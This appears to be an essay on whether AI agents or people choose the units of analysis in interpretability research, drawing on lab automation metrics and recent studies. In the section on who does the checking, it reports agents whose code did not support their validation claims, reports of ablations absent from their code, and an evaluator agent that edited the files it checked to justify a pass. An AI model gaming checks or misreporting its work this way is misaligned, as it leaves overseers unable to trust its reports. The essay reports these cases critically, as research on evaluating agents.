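None of these agents proposed a new kind of unit, which would be level five. This is only weak evidence that they couldn't, because most of the tasks gave them no way or no reason to propose one.

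In SAEScientist-Bench, people name the concept. One level up, the agent would instead have to find a group of features that matter for some behaviour and form its own hypothesis about them.

An agent at level three could move up by changing the parts it works with when no explanation fits. For example, after flagging a feature as polysemantic, InterpAgent could train a new autoencoder to separate the feature's meanings, then check whether the new features are easier to explain and still account for the same behaviour. Existing tools should make this possible.

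The step from level four to level five is harder to plan for, because nobody can specify the new unit in advance. In the two-neuron layer, it would mean going from describing neuron 1 more accurately to describing both neurons in terms of directions. The task would have to accept an answer in any unit and score it by how well it predicts the network's behaviour.

Haklay and colleagues' swapping test could form part of such a score. Attention heads are convenient to swap because researchers know where each one begins and ends. An agent that proposed a new unit could supply a procedure for finding and swapping examples of it in a network. If the agent claimed that two examples did the same job, researchers could swap them and check whether the model's predictions changed. They could do this even if the unit had no name and resembled nothing in the literature. Passing the test would not be enough,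 since an agent could divide a network into interchangeable parts that explain very little.

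## What laboratories' records show about who supplies the ideas

In most of the projects above, people set the unit before the agent started, and readers see only the work that somebody wrote up. AI companies can see much more in the logs of their researchers' daily work, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures from theirs. These figures cover AI research in general rather than interpretability, and most measure activity, such as hours, code and finished tasks. Only a few come close to measuring ideas.

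### Hours, code and words

In 2024, people at Anthropic used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Claude's share of the company's code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

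OpenAI published a similar figure for agents' working time in September 2026. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means 24.8 hours of running time, not three extra researchers per person. In the two-neuron layer, an agent could spend all that time recording neuron 1. By OpenAI's second report in November, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

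OpenAI also used Epoch AI's task list to sort its agents' text output by kind of work. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The planning figure is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because an idea can be very short. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of code and commentary in a day, including the suggestion "plot neuron 1 against neuron 2". Those roughly ten tokens make up 0.005% of its output, but they could matter more than all the rest. High-level planning would therefore be a tiny fraction of the text whether or not agents were supplying units.

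Anthropic tried to measure the division of labour more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude then rated how far AI had automated each task on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

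Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under a person's supervision. A broad prompt can easily specify the unit of analysis, as "find the features that respond to Portuguese" specifies features. The index also weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, so a choice that takes an afternoon counts for little. If a project would take people 320 hours, including four to choose the unit, Claude could lead 98.75% of the work even if people chose the unit.

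### Finished tasks

Counts of finished tasks are better than counts of hours because they show whether the work succeeded. In its September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify the outcomes of tasks researchers had delegated. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

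In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The Rundown AI reports the estimates.

| Time a person would need | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on OpenAI's findings, gives success rates of 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models. With the same agent, a researcher who delegated equal numbers of these two tasks would have an average success rate of 52%, while one who delegated four checks for every coding task would have 68%.

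It would also help to know what people did when they intervened. Telling an agent to restart a crashed job and telling it to look at directions instead of neurons each count as one intervention, but only the second supplies an idea. Interventions could become rarer because agents have started to think of directions themselves, or because researchers have learned to mention directions in the prompt.

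Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of tasks where the engineer wasn't sure what the answer looked like, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

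The engineer did not have to supply a method or a suspected cause, but everyone could agree that a solution would stop the crashes. A researcher who is unhappy with neurons as a unit has no such signal, for themselves or their agent, that a replacement has worked.

Anthropic's speed test has an even clearer goal. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

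Anthropic warns that the multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they do not translate into faster training of real models. The comparison between models is still fair because they all faced the same task. Like the optimisation benchmarks, it shows great progress at running and refining experiments towards a goal that people set.

### Choosing the next step

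Anthropic came closer to measuring research judgement by studying how investigations go wrong. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

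Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test behind the 64% figure used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The model could suggest a better step at most of those moments and still have worse judgement overall. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any faults in it remained unknown.

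Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours Claude.

The two results allow a rough estimate for ordinary research. If researchers go wrong at a share q of all moments, the model's step would be better at a share

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

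of them, assuming that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview.

| Moments when the researcher goes wrong | Moments when the model's step is better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |
| 100% | 64% |

Researchers would have to go wrong about two thirds of the time before Mythos Preview's choices were better overall. Even if they went wrong much less often, the model could still be a useful second opinion, provided they could tell which suggestion was better.

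The decisions in this test are also smaller than a choice of unit. Someone investigating a low benchmark score decides whether to check the data or the settings next, and can usually tell within hours if the decision was bad, but researchers took years to find out what was wrong with long lists of features.

### An open-ended project with a score

Agents had more freedom in the weak-to-strong project by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic describes it as its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap described earlier, while two human researchers closed 23%. In a hypothetical case where the weak supervisor got 60% of questions right and the strong model trained on correct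 answers got 80%, the agents' method would bring the strong model to 79.4% and the researchers' method to 64.6%.

The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. They used about $18,000 of computing over a combined 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working ordinary hours for a week would put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth as much, so the result does not show that an agent has better ideas per hour than a researcher. This may not matter to a laboratory, which can buy another 800 hours of agents' time much more easily than it can hire ten experienced researchers.

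Anthropic describes setting the direction as people's only meaningful role. This is still a large part of the conceptual input, because people chose the question and wrote the scoring rubric. The scores also showed the agents how well each idea had worked, so they could discard bad ideas without asking anyone.

In the later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents did about as well without a researcher's starting idea as with one. This shifts more of the work of coming up with methods to agents, but they again had a known fault to fix and a score to raise.

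Interpretability researchers could copy this arrangement if they agreed on a score that did not assume a unit of analysis. One such score is how well an explanation predicts the effect of editing a network. Without a score like this, a person would have to judge each of the agents' ideas, and 800 hours of agents' work could easily produce more than that person had time to read.

### Who gets credit for ideas

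OpenAI's November report contains one of the few published records of where ideas came from. Researchers traced a sample of the ideas behind two of the company's models. They credited people with those behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, as The Rundown AI reports.

If this is right, agents began to contribute to important ideas between one model and the next. Codex may have proposed an explanation that nobody had considered, or it may have plotted results in a way that made the explanation obvious to a researcher. Both could count as helping to generate an insight, but only the first would be conceptual input from the agent. People also misremember who thought of something, especially after a long conversation in which each built on the other's ideas.

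The same researchers criticised agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. This forecast deserves some weight because it comes from someone who sees the agents at work every day, but it is one person's view.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten would lose four people's ideas as well as their labour. If respondents meant it, they thought the team needed the agents' work more than it needed those four people's ideas. But the trade was hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed they could keep the six colleagues with the best ideas.

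Staff surveys are weak evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. The question also covered only projects that people would have worked on regardless, so it left out any that began with an idea from Claude. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

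Outside evaluators can make better estimates if they have access to a company's records. METR worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

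Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind these conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Records of ideas are harder to publish than records of how many hours agents ran, because a company can hardly document that an agent thought of a new training method without describing the method. Such records may be easier to publish for interpretability, because the companies publish much of that work anyway.

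### Backlogs of untested hypotheses

If people already have more ideas than they can test, ideas may not be the bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, includes a survey of 637 researchers from many sciences in the United States and Britain. About 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Anthropic similarly says its own staff have far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue.

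Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and used to think of nine. With AI it thinks of 14, so its backlog grows by four a month. Thinking of 28 would not increase the number it tests, but being able to test 20 would let it test all 14. The number of hypotheses is therefore not the bottleneck.

The quality of hypotheses might limit discovery even when a laboratory has more of them than it can test. If one hypothesis in fifty leads to a discovery, and nobody can tell in advance which, ten tests a month produce a discovery every five months on average. A better concept that raised the proportion to one in ten would increase the rate to one discovery a month with the same number of tests. A laboratory with a long queue of hypotheses about single neurons could therefore still badly need a better unit of analysis, and the lack of one may even be why the queue is long.

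The survey cannot distinguish these situations. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), study co-leader Mihai Codreanu says it did not specifically examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half the respondents said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, which would fit a growing supply of hypotheses about familiar units.

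Experiments in many sciences also take longer than those in interpretability. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, while an interpretability agent can test a hypothesis about an attention head in minutes. Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery more in fields where researchers can do everything on a computer. An interpretability team with good agents might clear its backlog and then run short of hypotheses, people to check the results, or concepts for forming better hypotheses.

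Scientists already ask AI for research questions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, breaks down the messages about ideas.

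| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine the scientist's own idea | 36% |
| Gave ChatGPT a specific question to work on | 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose a research question | 23% |
| Something else | 6% |

So people are involving AI in some of the broadest decisions as well as the details. But a scientist may ask AI for twenty research questions and use none of them. 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026) reports that Liao considers it an important open question how many ideas from AI end up in final papers.

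### Records an interpretability team could keep

An interpretability team could find out who supplied the units of analysis in its papers by searching its messages, code and agents' logs for the first use of each one. It would then note which person or agent produced the unit and what they had just read. OpenAI traced the ideas behind its models in a similar way, but a team with complete logs would not have to rely on memory.

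Logs of conversations between people would not be enough to show who supplies the ideas. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help to a main internal channel, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. As people take more of their questions to agents, more of the discussion that used to happen between colleagues will be in agents' logs.

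The search should also cover code, because a unit of analysis may be in use before it has a name. In the two-neuron layer, an agent might write a script that takes a fixed weighted sum of both activations, and label the result "score 3". A week later, a researcher might notice that score 3 is high whenever concept C is present and call it a direction. Someone who searched only for names would credit the researcher, although the agent changed the unit of analysis when it wrote the script.

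The prompt matters as much as the date in determining who supplied an idea. Suppose the agent wrote its script in response to the question "Why does neuron 1 give the same reading for B and C?" The researcher asked about one neuron, and the agent answered with a combination of neurons. If the question had been "Is there a combination of neurons that separates B from C?", the researcher would deserve most of the credit, even though the agent again wrote down the combination first.

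The table lists some other records that would help.

| Record | Sign that agents are supplying units | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First use of each unit in code or text | An agent used it before any person did | The prompt or a published paper suggested it |
| Interventions, sorted by content | People less often tell agents to change the unit | People now specify the unit in the prompt |
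| Agents' choices when the prompt names no unit | Agents depart from the units in their tools and reading | They are choosing at random |
| Units that agents proposed and people rejected | People later return to some of them | People thought of them again independently |

Rejected proposals could be the most useful of these records, and they are the easiest to lose because nobody writes a paper about them. If agents proposed no new units, the team would know that people were still supplying the concepts. If agents proposed dozens and people dismissed them all, the bottleneck might instead be the time or judgement needed to pick out a good one. The published work would look the same in both cases, because every unit in it would come from a person.

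A team would need to keep such records for years. Between 2013 and 2025, researchers proposed only about five of the units described in this report: directions, circuits, polytopes, learned features and weight components. At that rate, even if agents proposed every new unit from now on, about two years in three would pass without a new one anywhere in the field. A single team could easily wait much longer, so it could learn very little from a year of logs without a new unit from an agent. Rejected proposals and small changes to existing units should be more common, so the team could count those in the meantime.

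## How to tell a new unit of analysis from a renamed old one

Anyone searching an agent's logs for new units needs a way to recognise one. Names are a poor guide. "Belief head" was a new name for an old kind of part, while "score 3" was a throwaway label for something that really did change the unit of analysis. A proposed unit has a stronger claim to be both new and useful if:

- it predicts the effects of interventions that nobody used to find it;
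- it explains as much as existing units do, with a shorter description;
- it works in other networks;
- it has no one-for-one translation into existing units;
- independent researchers come to use it.

### Two invented proposals

Suppose researchers want to explain how a language model answers questions about family relationships. They have 40 relevant features from a sparse autoencoder. They prepare 200 edits to the model's activations, such as swapping the activations for "aunt" with those for "cousin" at one layer, and use the features to predict the model's answer after each edit. They get 120 right. Two agents then propose other units, which we'll call pivots and braids. Each braid is a pattern that runs through three layers.

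| | Number of units | Edits predicted | Average correlation with nearest known feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known features | 40 | 120 of 200 (60%) | |
| Pivots | 40 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.97 |
| Braids | 12 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0.31 |

The correlation compares how strongly two units respond across many inputs, and 1 would mean they rise and fall together exactly.

Pivots are the old features under another name. They predict no more edits, there are just as many of them, and a 40-entry glossary would translate any explanation in pivots into one in features. If the agent had found them without seeing the features, the match would be some evidence that the features are real, but it would not give researchers a new unit. Braids predict 30 more edits with 28 fewer units, and no single feature closely resembles any of them, so only braids are a serious candidate for a new unit, though even their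 results could be misleading.

### Prediction and length

The edits are a fair test only if researchers set them aside before the agents start and record every prediction before running the edits. Otherwise an agent can benefit from luck, as the agents in InnovationEval did. With 200 edits and a true accuracy of 60%, the score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If an agent tried 100 unrelated sets of units, each with that same true accuracy, the best would score about 69% on average. A score of 75% is therefore unlikely to be luck, and researchers could check this with a fresh batch of edits.

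Many edits also leave the model's answer unchanged. If 100 of the 200 edits did, a researcher could score 50% by always predicting no change. The known features would then score only 10 points above that rule, and braids 25 points above it.

A harder problem is that the held-out edits may resemble the ones the agent worked with. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory should earn credit for predictions in novel situations. It suggests trying interpretability methods on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A unit that predicts 75% of edits on ordinary questions but only 40% on jailbreaks might be of little use for safety.

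Counting units is a crude way to measure the length of a description. If each layer has 512 neurons, a feature's direction takes 512 numbers, so the 40 features take 20,480. A braid needs a direction in each of three layers, or 1,536 numbers, so the 12 braids take 18,432, which is still shorter. If braids ran through five layers, they would take 30,720 numbers, and the agent would have reduced the number of units by making each one more complicated. An agent could also hide complexity in the rules for using the units, so researchers should include the length of those rules.

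### Translation into existing units

Researchers can look for a translation by comparing each proposed unit with every known one, replacing it with the nearest match, and checking whether the predictions change. This would immediately expose the pivots as renamed units. One-for-one translation is a better test than translation into combinations, which can make a new unit look like a renamed one. In the two-neuron layer, for example, each concept's direction is a weighted sum of the two neurons, so directions translate perfectly into combinations of neurons even though they were a new unit.

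Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, allowed combinations but controlled how many parts they used. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for concepts in the form of directions in its activations. They rebuilt each direction from two sets of building blocks. One set came from AlphaZero's activations on positions from human games, and the other from its activations on positions from its own games. A concept's novelty score was

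error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Schut and colleagues compared how well building blocks from AlphaZero's games and from human games could rebuild each chess concept. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's blocks did better for every number of blocks they tried. Interpretability researchers could similarly compare how well old and new units rebuild a proposed unit.

A unit that matches nothing on an old list can still be of a familiar kind, because a longer list might have included it. Before calling braids a new kind of unit, researchers should train ordinary autoencoders with several list lengths and search every resulting list for a match.

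### Other networks and other researchers

For a unit to carry over to another network, the procedure that found it has to work there without redesign. Researchers would run the procedure on models of different sizes and from different companies, then repeat the prediction test. They should include a network with random weights. If braids looked just as good there, the procedure would be picking up structure in the text rather than anything the network had learned. A unit that fails to carry over can still be correct for the first network, because networks may differ.

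Use by other researchers takes the longest to measure. The best evidence would be papers by people who had no link to the original work and could easily have chosen another unit. Researchers also choose units because tools exist for them, and good ideas can go unnoticed for years, so use is an imperfect measure.

Agents make such use easier and therefore less informative. Anthropic reported that the middle layers of its models contain a set of directions that influence what the model says. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes testing this on open models by letting Claude Fable run experiments almost autonomously. Elie, who claims no expertise in the field, brainstormed with Fable and let it suggest some of the experiments. Fable thus allowed an outsider who would never have had time for this work to test a new idea across several models. But if agents built on the same model adopted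 braids in a hundred projects, those projects would be weak evidence that a hundred researchers found braids useful.

### The 2026 return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to abandon the neuron, its oldest unit of analysis. The dispute still shows how the same tests work on real evidence, and how much the results depend on how researchers apply them.

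Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, now thinks its interpretation of the evidence was wrong. The paper had also shown a car feature spreading into apparently unrelated dog neurons, where it seemed to be stored for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The result broadly held in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes.

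For language models, Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron's positive activations are one pole and its negative activations are the other. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Counting poles instead of neurons can change how many units have a single job, even though the network is the same. In the two-neuron layer, neither neuron has a single job, but three of the four poles do, because neuron 1 is positive only for A, and neuron 2 is positive only for B and negative only for C.

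Cammarata also explains why one neuron may detect things that look unrelated. One neuron began training as a detector of "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. It's a new account of how neurons develop, but the unit of analysis is still the neuron.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. Cammarata acknowledges this by calling the essay a working hypothesis. Judging whether a neuron looks interpretable is also a weak test, because random directions passed it in 2013.

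Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", although the inputs seem unrelated. An automated description based on what activates the neuron had missed the shared output.

They tested their interpretations of neurons by switching the neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These tests give better evidence than inspection alone, though they don't rule out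 neurons that respond to unrelated inputs at different times.

Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the J-lens, which nudges a middle layer's activations and measures the average effect on the final layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text contribute very noisy measurements to that average, and built a version that mostly discards them. Repeating the 1% estimate with this improved version would be worthwhile.

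The most direct published test of prediction is in Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Research agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy to pass, because the description "Portuguese" would separate Portuguese from random English even if the neuron also responded to Spanish.

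Two other results are harder to explain away. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, and divide a neuron's work into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest, so modes usually map one-to-one onto neurons.

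#### What opponents answer

Tigges and colleagues also found that, for each token, they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a short list of neurons can account for most of what the model does. A critique, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of standard models tested, though only by a factor of 1.4 in Granite.

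So the finding carries over when measured by share but looks much worse by length, because nobody could read an explanation that named 286,000 neurons. Those neurons support the whole prediction, though, and an explanation of one behaviour might need far fewer. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate but has not done so yet.

A small rise in loss may also hide a lot of damage. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes this point about ablation in general. A large model with 95% of its circuits destroyed might still predict most common words about right, because the remaining 5% would be enough for easy cases. The same change in output can therefore mean much more destruction in a large model than in a small one. Researchers would have to check difficult and unusual inputs separately to address this problem.

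Some of the disagreement may come from studying different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Another is that Bushnaq and his colleagues found fewer active weight components than neurons in the MLP layers. If this is right, neurons could be a good unit in the MLP layers, and learned directions could be a good unit in the residual stream.

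Other researchers had begun to use neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

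#### The part agents played

In all of this work, people chose the neuron as the unit of analysis. Agents described neurons for Goodfire and picked some out for Shone and Dunlap, which is at most the third level on the scale of contributions. But agents may have affected the choice indirectly. Cammarata's case for studying networks directly includes the prospect of running experiments "at agentic scale". A unit that requires a separate investigation of every neuron is much more attractive when agents can do the investigating than when people have to. Agents can therefore change which unit researchers prefer by making experiments easier to run, even when no agent has proposed a unit.

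### Who does the checking

Each of these tests takes work, and agents can propose units much faster than people can check them. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because experiments run on a computer, toolkits already exist, and researchers can test most claims by intervening on the model. Agents could already run the experiments. Tan argued that the bottleneck in 2025 was reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it, and that automation would not advance the field unless evaluation was also partly automated.

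Tan gave examples of what reviewers have to catch. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on a list the agent had been given. Other agents reported ablation studies that did not appear in their code.

Tan, with Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, built an evaluator called MechEvalAgent (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026). It reads a study's plan and report, reruns the code, tries the findings on new models or data, and then fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects: ten replications by agents, ten open-ended studies by agents, and ten projects by people. More than 90% had at least one fault in reproducibility. In one replication, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. In another project, switching off the supposedly important circuit had only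 0.73 times the effect of switching off random parts.

Human judges found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the judges had missed. If all 138 were real, the judges found 63% of them and MechEvalAgent found 86%. The judges took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects done by agents and about an hour for those done by people. It agreed with the judges more than 80% of the time when it could run code, and about 45% of the time when it couldn't.

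This comparison has some weaknesses. The judges were three of the paper's authors, with only one judging each project. MechEvalAgent ran three times and reported a fault if any run found one, which helps it catch faults but also raises the risk of false alarms. In early trials, it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, against its instructions. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated this problem.

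MechEvalAgent's checklist covers reproducibility and generalization, which are part of what a new unit requires. Bai and colleagues leave judgments of novelty to people. Software could do some of the matching needed to expose pivots, but a person would probably still have to decide whether braids were a new kind of unit or an odd set of features.

If units become easier to propose, a field can take longer to recognise a good one, because there are more proposals to sort through. Suppose automated tests accept 90% of genuinely new units and mistakenly accept 5% of the rest. If agents propose 100 units and two are new, about two new units and five others pass. If agents propose 1,000 and still only two are new, about 50 others pass with them. Checking all 1,000 by hand, at 2.2 hours each, would take 2,200 hours, more than one person's working year.

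*Prospects for alignment automation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for automating interpretability on the grounds that progress could be verified automatically, but warns that simple automation may help only with well-specified problems. Scoring held-out predictions is a well-specified problem. But as Tan pointed out, nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator. Researchers could start by planting renamed features among real proposals and counting how many of the renamed ones the evaluator accepts.

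### Units that people cannot understand

Anthropic (2023) objected that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". An agent's unit could have the same fault and still predict the effects of edits very well. Researchers might look at the strongest examples of a braid, for instance, and see nothing in common.

People may be able to learn such a unit even if they cannot recognise it at first. Schut and colleagues tested whether concepts they found in AlphaZero could be taught, using an earlier version of the program as the student. For each concept, they chose a student that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Discarding the concepts that failed this teaching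 test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

Four leading grandmasters then tried positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and were tested again on different ones. All of them improved, and because the positions had changed, they had not merely memorised moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood plans like this.

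The study is encouraging, but it included only four people, and the concepts had already been filtered for teachability, so it cannot show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn. The researchers had also decided in advance that a concept would be a direction in activation space, so the chess concepts they found in AlphaZero were new, but people had chosen the unit of analysis.

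The same method would work for braids. Researchers could predict the effects of some edits, study examples with the braids labelled, and then predict the effects of new edits. A control group would spend the same time studying the known features. If the first group improved more, its members would have learned something useful from braids, even if they could not yet describe it.

Researchers would disagree about whether braids belonged in interpretability if nobody could learn to use them. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger says he doesn't consider prediction and control the core idea of mechanistic interpretability, which people in the field often describe as basic science or reverse engineering. On this view, an accurate prediction from an incomprehensible unit leaves the main work undone, because we would have replaced a network we don't understand with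 a smaller description we don't understand either.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind takes a more practical approach and wants researchers to judge their work by testable tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems. By this standard, braids would be valuable if researchers could use them to predict that a model was about to deceive its user, including through new kinds of deception, even if no one could say what a braid was.

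The practical view is strongest in monitoring, where researchers can count missed cases and false alarms. It is weaker when something has already gone wrong. Lindsey says Anthropic's priorities have changed partly because of the need for root-cause analysis and clear public communication about misaligned behaviour. An investigator who could say only that braid 7 had been unusually active would have explained little. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether an alarm had detected deception or some topic that happened to accompany it in the tests.

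An agent might help by translating a braid's role in each case, for example by predicting that removing one sentence from the prompt will stop the model from lying. People could check that prediction without understanding braids in general. But they would need to pick some of the cases themselves, so that they don't rely on the agent to choose them all.

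## How long people can go on leading the choice of units

People might keep choosing the units of interpretability research because they are better at it than agents. They might also keep the decision after agents become better at it, just as a hospital may want a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis that a program makes more accurately. Forecasts of AI capabilities can help show whether people will still be better at choosing units, but not whether they should keep the decision if they aren't.

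### Why agents might overtake people soon

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Models once failed to explain why a joke is funny or to solve linguistic riddles, and later learned to do both. Claude's growing success at improving on researchers' weaker decisions, described earlier, fits this pattern. Anthropic adds that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. Nobody yet measures how well a model chooses units of analysis, so applying the curve to that ability assumes that it will develop as the others have. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, but thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

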